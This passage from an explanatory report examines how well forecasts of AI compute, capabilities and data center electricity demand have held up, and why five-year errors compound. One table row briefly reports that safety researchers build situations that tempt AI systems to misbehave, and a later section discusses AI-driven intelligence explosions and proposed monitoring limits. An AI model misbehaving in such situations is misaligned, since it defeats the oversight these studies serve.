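The newer figure of threefold a year is uncertain too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute required halves every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year, Gundlach and colleagues found about threefold, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed fourfold. Over five years, the differences compound to give gains of anywhere from 180-fold to 1,000-fold.

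### A number that appears twice

The Astral Codex Ten retrospective reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. That figure needs checking, because the retrospective gives the same number for the measured growth in training compute alone. The measured figures are consistent with each other, since 3.6-fold growth in training compute times 3.0-fold algorithmic progress is 10.8, close to the retrospective's 10.7 for effective compute.

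The forecast figure of 3.6-fold growth a year is probably a slip, because it does not fit Cotra's inputs. Spending that doubles every two years grows 1.4-fold a year, a compute price that halves every 2.5 years adds a factor of 1.3, and algorithmic progress adds another 1.3. Multiplied together, these make effective compute grow about 2.4-fold a year. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which built on Cotra's, originally assumed about 2.5-fold.

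The correction widens the gap in growth rates. Over five years, the difference between 10.7-fold and 3.6-fold annual growth compounds to 230-fold, while the difference between 10.7-fold and 2.4-fold compounds to about 1,700-fold. Neither number is the error in Cotra's forecast for 2025, because the 2.4-fold rate applies only after that year and Cotra expected spending to grow much faster before then.

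The effect on the date is easiest to see with a single threshold. Suppose transformative AI requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the value for the medium horizon, and start from Grok 4's compute in mid-2025:

| Inputs | Gain from better methods, 2020 to 2025 | Growth in effective compute after 2025 | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.7-fold | 2.4-fold a year | 2044 |
| Cotra's, with measured algorithmic progress | 243-fold | 5.6-fold a year | 2032 |
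| Measured growth for everything | 243-fold | 10.8-fold a year | 2030 |

Replacing one input moves the date by 12 years, and also correcting the growth of training compute moves it by only two more years. The calculation ignores Cotra's limits on spending and algorithmic progress, assumes that today's growth rates last, and treats the threshold as known.

That last assumption affects the forecast date. The retrospective takes its measurements from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, and notes that the updated model gives a date of 2030 for a fully automated economy. Faster growth alone moved that date from about 2040 to late 2034, which is only about half of the change. Crox also cut the compute requirement 5,000-fold because he judged that AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Someone who accepts all the measured growth rates but not that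 judgment gets a date several years later.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains why a small percentage matters so much in models of this type. Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE include AI systems that help with AI research, so they require an estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them. The percentage of tasks that today's systems can do sets the calculation's starting point on that path.

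It is also too early to call Cotra's median date of 2052 wrong, although one of the forecast's inputs clearly was. The forecast gave a 10% probability to the years before 2031, so no outcome in 2026 can contradict it. People who say that 2052 was about 20 years too late are comparing it with newer forecasts, including Cotra's own revision to 2040 in 2022.

### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejected using comparisons with biology to predict when AI would arrive, partly because he thought some new method would make the compute calculation irrelevant. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought that either existing methods would succeed quickly or the many people looking for better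 ones would find them before the 2050s.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the new method has not appeared, and existing ones have improved fairly predictably. But Yudkowsky's reasoning about dates held up, because it did not depend on whether progress came from the new method or existing ones.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, gives Yudkowsky more credit, citing test-time compute, the practice of letting a model do more computing before it answers. Earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT models each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4 and still improved a great deal. The dispute is partly about whether to call test-time compute algorithmic progress, which would make it one more reason why 30% a year was too low, or a new method, which Yudkowsky predicted.

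The reply also objects to averaging the anchors. Averaging helps when several sound methods give slightly different answers, but nematode worms account for over 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor, and it is hard to see how they bear on how much computing it takes to train an AI. A process that produces one such estimate may have produced other bad ones. Astral Codex Ten responds that the extreme anchors cancel out, since keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This addresses the concern that the extreme anchors distort the result, but the process that produced them may still be unreliable.

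Choosing the wrong anchor matters less when effective compute grows faster. A thousandfold error in the threshold would move the forecast date by about eight years at Cotra's growth rate and by about three at the measured rate.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist thought that the report mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the long decline in the price of computing, would continue. This objection has mattered little so far. But Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing what turned out to be the most important weakness, that the figure for algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research correctly guessed that progress would be faster. Hobbhahn added that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values where it needed ranges. With a range of 1.3 to 3 for algorithmic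 progress, the example above would have given dates from 2032 to 2044.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a story that described AI year by year up to 2026. It is one of the few forecasts of AI's abilities that are more than five years old. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through it with Kokotajlo:

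| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2023: AI revenue covers training costs of more than $100 million | Right. OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year |
| 2024: the US and China fight over chip restrictions | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| 2024: no substantially bigger models | Wrong. Developers trained some |
| 2024: the chip shortage eases as new factories open | Wrong. The factories were late and the shortage got worse |
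| 2024 to 2026: AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into political camps | Mostly wrong |
| 2025: models improve by working longer before they answer, in groups that check each other's work | Right |
| 2025: useful agents, which developers train on games such as Diplomacy | Right about the agents. Developers trained them on coding, mathematics and web research |
| 2025: safety researchers set up situations that tempt AI to misbehave, then argue about the results | Right |
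| 2026: AI assistants become common | Right |
| 2026: assistants play video games with their users | Wrong. It costs too much |
| 2026: hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Too low. Kokotajlo now puts the number in the billions |

Kokotajlo used compute for only part of the forecast, estimating the size of future models by extending trends in Cotra's work. To predict what the models would do, Kokotajlo asked what the obvious next step would be once each technology existed. For example, a program that predicts text can be trained to hold a conversation, then to write notes to itself while it works, then to search the web.

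The story's predictions about chip supply were its least accurate. Kokotajlo agrees that it overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, but not that it was too optimistic about the physical world in general. A planner who trusted the story because its software predictions had been accurate would have expected plenty of chips in 2024, when memory for AI chips was running short.

The record is impressive but hard to score. The story gives no probabilities, Kokotajlo admits he had some luck in getting the exact years right, and both graders admire it. Collier also chose it after it had turned out well. In 2021, other people also wrote about the future of AI, and few people go back to grade the stories that turned out wrong. Kokotajlo mentions some forecasters who were too early, including Amodei, who had expected human-level AI by now.

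### AI 2027's first year

*AI 2027* is a similar scenario for 2025 to 2027, with more numbers. In it, AI takes over all coding work at AI companies in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each numerical prediction by pace, where 100% means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 50% means half as fast. For example, the scenario had leading AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, which is a pace of about a third.

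The overall figure was about 65%, but it depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions are about compute, and most of those were on pace. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. If the compute predictions were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged about 53%. The group preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66% and keeps compute from making up nearly half of the score. These lower figures are the better guide to AI's abilities, since a forecaster could reach 75% largely by knowing how many chips companies had ordered.

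The largest training run was the possible exception among the compute predictions. The group's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but this guess is very uncertain because companies disclose so little.

Scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, rose much more slowly than forecast. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and the group expected 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. By the end of the year it had reached 81%, while forecasters in a separate survey had expected 88%.

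On another measure, the forecast's grade depends on which version of it is used. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of coding task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Progress was 104% as fast as the forecasters' original model predicted, but only 66% as fast as their published curve, because the published graph contained an error. The forecasters also lowered their estimate of how much AI had sped up AI research in early 2025. That revision puts the whole prediction behind schedule, although part of the shortfall comes from the starting estimate, as it did with Mills's estimate for the Internet.

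Revenue, by contrast, exceeded the scenario's forecasts. The scenario projected revenue of $18 billion a year for OpenAI by the end of 2025, and the company reached about $20 billion. For 2026, the scenario projected $55 billion for the leading company, which Anthropic has since passed by a wide margin.

If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the step from automated coding to superhuman AI would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group pushed this estimate back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in compute and research staff to slow. Events in 2026 soon gave reason to doubt that progress would stay below the predicted pace.

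### Who foresaw the surge in mathematics?

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Neither Cotra's report nor *AI 2027* included a forecast for this benchmark. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it grew about 16-fold in those 14 months, but there is no accepted rule for converting that growth into a rise from 5% to 97.6%. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while the problems are out of reach, climb steeply once models can solve typical ones, and flatten when only the hardest or faulty ones remain. In 2025, SWE-bench was already on the upper, flatter part of its curve, while FrontierMath's hardest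 tier was at the bottom.

In January 2026 Cotra made ten forecasts for the year, half with a probability of about 80% and half with about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's blog, gives their status in mid-August:

| Area | Given about 80% | Status | Given about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
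| Organizing | Plan a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Plan a wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | A film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | A simple two-hour story game | Probably done | A ten-hour text adventure as good as a leading one | Not done |
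| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done in spirit |

If Cotra's probabilities were well calibrated, about four of the first five and one of the second five should happen by the end of the year. By August, about three of the first five and one of the second five had happened. Cotra judged that progress had been 30% to 50% faster than expected, mostly because of mathematics.

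Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. Cotra had given a publishable paper only a 20% chance, and counted it as done only in spirit because some people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write one. A 20% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens, but later results went far beyond one paper. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), in the six months to early December AI helped resolve a large part of 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, compared with an earlier record of four in a year.

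Crox's report card came closer in early 2025, with a scenario that it labeled aggressive. In that scenario, AI would master the first three levels of FrontierMath around the end of 2025 and soon afterward do most of the research for some papers in mathematics and computer science. AI would also be able to do all economic tasks by the end of 2026. The scenario was right about mathematics but badly wrong about nearly everything else.

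### Benchmarks and real work

In mathematics the benchmark did predict a real effect, because a proof that a computer can check is useful as soon as it exists. Most work is harder to check. A wedding planner has to deal with caterers who change their prices and guests who reply late, and nobody can verify the plan until the wedding day. Cotra expected AI's lack of reliability and judgment to matter most in projects like this. Cotra also noted that the forecasts covered tasks that are easy to specify, and therefore easier for AI than typical work.

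Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but Fable scored 17 points higher on the staff's work. An exactly correct forecast of both models' benchmark scores would have missed that difference.

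Even measurements of AI's effect on coding speed can disagree. In *AI 2027*, AI nearly doubles the speed of AI research by the end of 2026. In a randomized trial, METR found that open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Technical staff at Anthropic later reported in a survey that AI had about doubled their coding speed. The tools had improved in between, but people may also overestimate how much time they save. AI Futures Project points out that doubling coding speed would speed up AI research by much less, because researchers would still have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

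For data center planners, revenue is a more useful measure of AI's ability than any test score, because it shows what customers will pay for. In 2025, revenue was slightly above the forecast in *AI 2027*, while scores on SWE-bench, a coding test, were far below it. A planner who lowered a forecast of compute demand because of the coding scores would have done so just before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

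## Why do errors become so large over five years?

Errors become large over five years mainly because growth compounds. A forecaster who is slightly wrong about the yearly growth factor repeats the mistake every year. Random surprises add to the error, and five years is long enough for the trend to change.

### Compounding

AI compute that grows by a factor of 2.0, 2.5 or 3.0 a year grows 32-fold, 98-fold or 243-fold in five years. After one year, a forecast based on 2.5 is only 25% above one based on 2.0, but after five years it is three times as high.

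Forecasters usually can't tell in time which annual growth factor is right. After one year, forecasts that use factors of 2.0 and 2.5 differ by 25%, which can easily be less than the error in estimates of chip sales. One forecast is about double the other only after three years, when a power plant meant for the fifth year should already be under construction.

If a forecast's annual growth factor is 10% too high, the forecast will be 61% too high after five years, whatever the true growth rate. For AI compute, this means expecting growth of 2.75 times a year instead of 2.5, which is an easy mistake. Total US electricity use grew 2.4% in 2025, and hardly anyone would make the same error there because they would have to expect growth of almost 13% a year.

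### How fast errors grew for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly the errors of simple trend forecasts grow. They collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer, and ran hindcasts. For each possible starting year, they averaged the five most recent yearly changes in cost, projected that average forward and compared the result with the actual cost. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead.

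Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random surprise. Later years do not undo the surprise, so one bad year shifts the whole path that follows. In the simplest form of the model, the variance of the error in the logarithm is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years of data and σ is the typical size of the yearly surprises. The first term grows because every year adds a new surprise. The second exists because the forecaster knows only the average of m noisy years, not the true drift. An error in that average grows in proportion to τ, so its variance grows with τ².

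Suppose AI compute has grown 2.5-fold a year, with σ = 0.3 and m = 5. One year ahead, the variance is 0.09 × 1.2, or about 0.11, and the 80% range extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Five years ahead, the variance is 0.09 × 10 = 0.9, and the factor is about 3.4. The central forecast of 98-fold growth has an 80% range of 29-fold to 330-fold.

Half of that variance comes from future surprises and half from uncertainty about the growth rate. With 16 years of data instead of five, the range would narrow to about 36-fold to 260-fold. But no one has 16 years of data on the current AI boom, and a forecaster who thinks a new trend began in 2024 has less than three.

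The range of 29 to 330 is probably too narrow. It assumes that σ is known, although the forecaster has to estimate it from the same five years, and that each year's surprise is independent of the last. In the hindcasts, the squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest form predicts. Farmer and Lafond could match these errors by assuming that surprises in neighboring years tend to go in the same direction.

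Even σ = 0.3 may be too low. Technologies that improved faster also had larger surprises, and Farmer and Lafond's fitted curve would give a σ of about 0.48 for a quantity that changes 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how much each change matters:

| Version of the illustration | 80% range for growth over five years |
|---|---|
| Simplest form, σ = 0.3 | 29 to 330 |
| σ estimated from the same five years | 23 to 420 |
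| σ estimated, and surprises correlated | About 15 to 630 |
| Simplest form, σ = 0.48 | 14 to 670 |

Applying the model to AI compute also goes beyond the evidence. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts of cost, and their early work suggested that production departs from a steady exponential trend more readily than cost does. They also dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which technologies to drop.

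Still, the results give some support to extrapolation. The errors showed no significant bias toward overestimates or underestimates for the first 11 years. Some of the 53 trends broke, but not badly or often enough to make the forecasts useless.

### A poorly measured starting point

The formula takes today's value as given, but for data centers that value is itself an estimate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the United States has no complete inventory of data centers and their electricity use, and that until recently many utilities did not track them as a separate type of customer. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, by the energy-efficiency advocate Amory Lovins (2025), says in one place that AI uses about a quarter of data centers' electricity and in another cites an estimate of 11% for 2025. Two forecasters who chose different figures from this paper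 would start with values that differ by more than a factor of two.

A wrong starting point, like the one in Mills's forecast for the Internet, makes every later year wrong by the same factor. A wrong figure does more damage if it distorts the growth rate, because that error compounds each year. Suppose a forecaster measures growth over three years, and the oldest figure is 20% too low while the newest is right. The measured annual growth factor will be about 8% too high, and the five-year forecast will be 45% too high, even though today's value is correct.

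### Ceilings that do not show yet

Growth that eventually reaches a ceiling often follows an S-curve, which looks almost exactly like an exponential at first. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling it has used up. The table compares three such curves with an exponential that grows 2.5-fold a year:

| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Growth in the first year | Level after five years |
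|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.38-fold | 23 |
| 100 | 2.46-fold | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.50-fold | 89 |
| None | 2.50-fold | 98 |

In the first year, the growth factors differ by about 5% at most, far less than the ordinary scatter in the data. By the fifth year, the highest level is more than four times the lowest. Early data therefore contain almost no information about the ceiling, so fitting an S-curve to them does not help much. The forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from something else, such as how much money or electricity is available.

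Solar power shows how much the choice matters. Farmer and Lafond noted that a simple extrapolation would have solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027. The IEA's scenario for high use of renewables had solar panels generating 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. The extrapolation was far too high, since solar is nowhere near 20% of the world's energy with a year to go. But assuming an early ceiling can be just as serious a mistake, as it was for those who expected spending on AI training to level off in 2022.

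### Inputs that are wrong together

Most infrastructure forecasts multiply several inputs, such as the number of chips, the power each one draws and how busy it is. A forecast might have four inputs, each typically off by 30%. If the errors are independent, some will cancel and the result will typically be off by a factor of about 1.7. If all four inputs are 30% too high, the result will be almost 2.9 times the true value.

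The errors in AI forecasts are often correlated. A boom in AI use leads companies to buy more chips, run them harder and keep old ones longer, while a slump does the opposite. Lovins lists published estimates of the resulting uncertainty in data centers' electricity use. For 2030, they range from a little more than twofold (EPRI) to sevenfold (a set of outside estimates cited by the IEA). A wide spread between forecasts may partly reflect different definitions, and close agreement would be little evidence of accuracy if they all used the same chip figures.

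A local utility also can't easily average out errors in the size and timing of single projects. If 100 proposed factories of 10 MW each have an even chance of opening, the utility can plan for 500 MW and will usually be within 100 MW. If it instead has one proposed 1 GW data center with the same odds, it will get either nothing or twice the 500 MW forecast. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that large data centers cluster in a few places, so mistakes about where and when they connect put stress on particular substations and lines. Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 2 GW in December 2024 and expanded the plan to 5 GW in 2026, so even a perfect forecast of the original project would have been 3 GW below the new plan.

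### Efficiency and rebound

When AI becomes more efficient, each task takes less compute, but people may respond by using AI more, which economists call rebound. If efficiency improves by a factor of k and prices fall by the same factor, total compute changes by a factor of k^(ε − 1), where ε measures how strongly use responds to price. After a tenfold improvement, total compute falls to about a third if ε is 0.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and more than triples if ε is 1.5. A forecaster who predicts the efficiency gain perfectly can therefore still be wrong about whether demand for compute rises or falls.

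Investors faced this problem in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed impressively with much less computing than expected. By some accounts that Lovins cites, DeepSeek's methods could cut training energy by 90% to 95%. Shares of Nvidia and several power producers fell sharply. Within days, an analyst who had written that data centers made up about 75% of the growth in most electricity forecasts was asking "whether the data center boom is done before it ever truly started."

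Hyperscalers still increased their spending by more than 50% in 2025, and the electricity use of AI-focused data centers rose by about the same percentage. These increases do not prove that DeepSeek's efficiency raised demand, because companies had already planned much of that spending and no one knows what they would have spent without it. Lovins also notes that DeepSeek's model may use more energy when it answers questions, which would offset some of the savings from training.

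The savings may also have been less surprising than they seemed. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, a 10- to 20-fold saving is two to three years of ordinary progress. A forecaster who subtracted DeepSeek's savings from a trend that already included that progress would have counted part of the gain twice.

Lovins expects the energy used per AI answer to fall by about 75% a year. At that rate, use would have to quadruple every year to keep electricity demand level. Use would have to grow sixfold for demand to rise by half, as demand at AI-focused data centers did in 2025. Small changes in the growth of use or in efficiency can turn rising demand into falling demand. If use grew fourfold while efficiency improved fivefold, electricity demand would fall by 20% in a year.

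### Shocks, and forecasts that change the outcome

Past data may not show that a policy or financial shock is coming. If such a shock has a 10% chance of happening each year (an illustrative figure), it has a 41% chance of happening within five years. Ignoring it is therefore often safe in a one-year forecast but much riskier in a five-year one.

Many states compete for data centers with tax breaks. Georgia, for example, exempts qualifying equipment from sales tax, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts at least nine states that have considered repealing such incentives. A repeal in one state might make its utilities' forecasts badly wrong while barely affecting the national total, because developers could build elsewhere. A credit shock would be harder for developers to avoid, since it would raise borrowing costs everywhere.

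Forecasts can also influence what gets built. US utilities raised their five-year spending plans by 20% in a year, largely because they expect more demand. Once a utility has built new plants, it has a strong reason to find customers for them, so a high forecast can cause some of the growth it predicted. But if the cost of the new plants raises electricity prices, customers may use less, and demand may fall short of the forecast.

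A forecast that is too low can look accurate in hindsight, because data centers cannot use electricity that the utility is unable to deliver. Suppose a utility plans for 1 GW of new data centers and has to turn away another 2 GW. It will record 1 GW of new demand, exactly as forecast. This may be one reason so few past forecasts look clearly too low.

### Who publishes the forecasts

Farmer and Lafond warn that vested interests and herding can bias expert forecasts. They cite US forecasts of the cost of nuclear power, which were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Averaging many forecasts does not remove a bias that most of them share.

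Five-year forecasts are especially vulnerable to small biases, which are hard to notice at first but compound each year. If a company expects AI compute to grow 2.5-fold a year but publishes a forecast of 2.7-fold, and its expectation is correct, the forecast will be 8% too high after one year, which looks like ordinary error. After five years it will be 47% too high.

Utilities may gain from high forecasts, but other groups have reasons to prefer low forecasts or to warn about high ones. The three main US credit-rating agencies warned in 2024 that utilities could overestimate data center demand, and an agency looks bad if a utility it rated highly cannot pay its debts. Lovins argues that new gas, coal and nuclear plants are unnecessary, which is easier to argue if demand forecasts are too high. These interests are a reason to check a forecast's inputs, but they do not show whether the forecast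 is too high or too low.

### A break in pretraining loss

A sudden change in trend is the hardest case, because a forecaster has to decide whether to believe it before there is much data. One such change appeared in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presented OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers progress on this measure central to understanding how AI advances.

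*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same material from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Over five years, the first rate would lower the loss by 0.11 and the second by 0.78. Neither line can continue forever, because some text is impossible to predict.

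Part of the break could come from the measurement. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on little data. The post gives reason to doubt that this explains the change, since loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then fell a great deal by GPT-6.2.

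gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. The pseudonymous author does not claim that this is definitely true, only that other explanations have to beat it.

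If that account is right, the best guide to the future is the average rate across the slow and fast periods. METR's lines imply that the loss falls by an average of roughly 0.05 a year from late 2022 to late 2026. That is about twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one, and over five years it would lower the loss by around 0.24. If AI-run research caused the break, the new rate could last or even increase. Less than a year of data is too little to show which explanation is right.

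The break is also weaker evidence about AI's abilities than it seems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practice tasks such as coding. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that this stage does not affect pretraining loss.

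AI's abilities had already accelerated while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration in one of its four metrics, which is based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code. Someone who watched only pretraining loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration and might have thought it began with the 2026 break.

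### Will AI speed up its own progress?

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

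The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. A planner who accepts these estimates still has to allow for a roughly one-in-five chance of a very different world within the planning period.

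One source of disagreement is how much AI research depends on compute. AI can supply ideas and write code, but running experiments still takes compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes research labor four times as productive and compute stays the same, progress becomes only 2.1 times as fast. If research compute also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast.

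Tadepalli applies this to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which by Tadepalli's account attributes 80% of the recent acceleration of research at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is less than 50%, because more productive researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more research compute. Outsiders cannot easily check either figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

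Even with the same hardware, AI might improve the methods for training AI fast enough to set off an intelligence explosion. One objection is that some improvements work well only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times as efficient. Without more compute, researchers would get less from such discoveries than past data suggest. Davidson thinks this weakens the case for an explosion only slightly, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and their runs change little in size over that time. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would test the guess.

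Faster research could raise demand for chips, since experiments need compute and better models attract more users. It could also lower the compute needed for each task. If, after two years, faster research raised the annual growth of AI compute from 2.5-fold to fourfold (again an illustration), compute would grow 400-fold over five years instead of 98-fold. That is above the 29-to-330-fold range, which assumes that the underlying growth rate does not change.

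Companies could also decide to slow down. Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but listed drawbacks of using loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A forecast of very fast progress might therefore lead to limits that make it wrong, or those limits might only shift the progress to another stage of training.

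### The case for an investment bust

Lovins warned in May 2025 that companies and utilities could overbuild by hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the data centers that opened might not earn enough, because no one knew how much customers would pay for AI. Efficiency was also improving so quickly that expensive equipment could become obsolete almost as fast as companies built it.

The mismatch in lifetimes matters most for the power supply. A gas or nuclear plant may need 20 to 30 years to pay for itself, while AI chips can lose most of their value within a few years. Lovins compares such a plant to a 1976 Cray-1 supercomputer, which eventually cost more to power for a year than to replace. Someone who builds a plant for one AI data center is therefore betting on decades of rapid growth in AI services, unless other customers can use the electricity.

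Lovins acknowledges that older chips can still run newer software, and that owners can sell them or move them to cheaper work. Data center buildings also last longer than the chips inside them. These are reasons to expect prices to fall before a mass shutdown. Lower prices could revive demand if customers respond strongly enough.

So far, demand has been stronger than the warning suggested. Anthropic's revenue has risen sharply, and shortages of memory and grid connections have held back construction more than a lack of customers has. But Lovins gave no date for a bust, so a year and a half of growth does not refute the argument. Companies also have more to lose now, because hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing faster than their operating cash flow, making them more dependent on lenders and investors.

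A bust would cause a much larger error in a forecast of annual chip sales than in a forecast of all chips sold. Suppose companies buy AI chips equal to 32 million H100s in 2026 and sales grow 2.5-fold in each of the next two years, reaching 200 million in 2028. Then sales fall by half in 2029 and stay there through 2031. A forecaster who had assumed steady 2.5-fold growth would overestimate sales in 2031 by a factor of 31, but would overestimate all chips sold by then by a factor of only about eight, because the chips from the boom years would still count. A chipmaker that had built factories for 2031 sales would therefore suffer from a larger error than a utility that had built for the total.

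## Can supply limits and construction times narrow the range?

Supply limits and construction times can narrow the range for the next two years or so, because most very large data centers that will open by then are already under construction. For 2031, supply limits mainly give a ceiling. The world probably cannot make enough chips for AI's power needs to keep doubling every year until then. But estimated ceilings can be too low. By the end of 2026, US AI data centers will probably have as much power as a 2024 study estimated they could get by 2030.

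### The scarcest input

A training run needs chips, power and data at the same time, so more of one won't help if another is in short supply. To estimate the largest run possible in a given year, a forecaster can estimate how much of each will exist, work out how large a run each amount would support, and take the smallest result.

A forecaster who uses only the central estimate for each input will set this ceiling too high, because any input may turn out scarcer than expected. If four inputs each have an independent 80% chance of being sufficient, the chance that all four will be sufficient is only 41%. In practice the inputs are linked, since a boom brings more money for both chips and power.

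Epoch AI took both effects into account in August 2024, when it simulated whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four limits:

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power at sites across the US | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
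| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | Does not apply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Together, the limits allowed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. Fourfold annual growth would reach about that level by 2030, so the trend could continue until then. Power would probably run short first, followed by chips.

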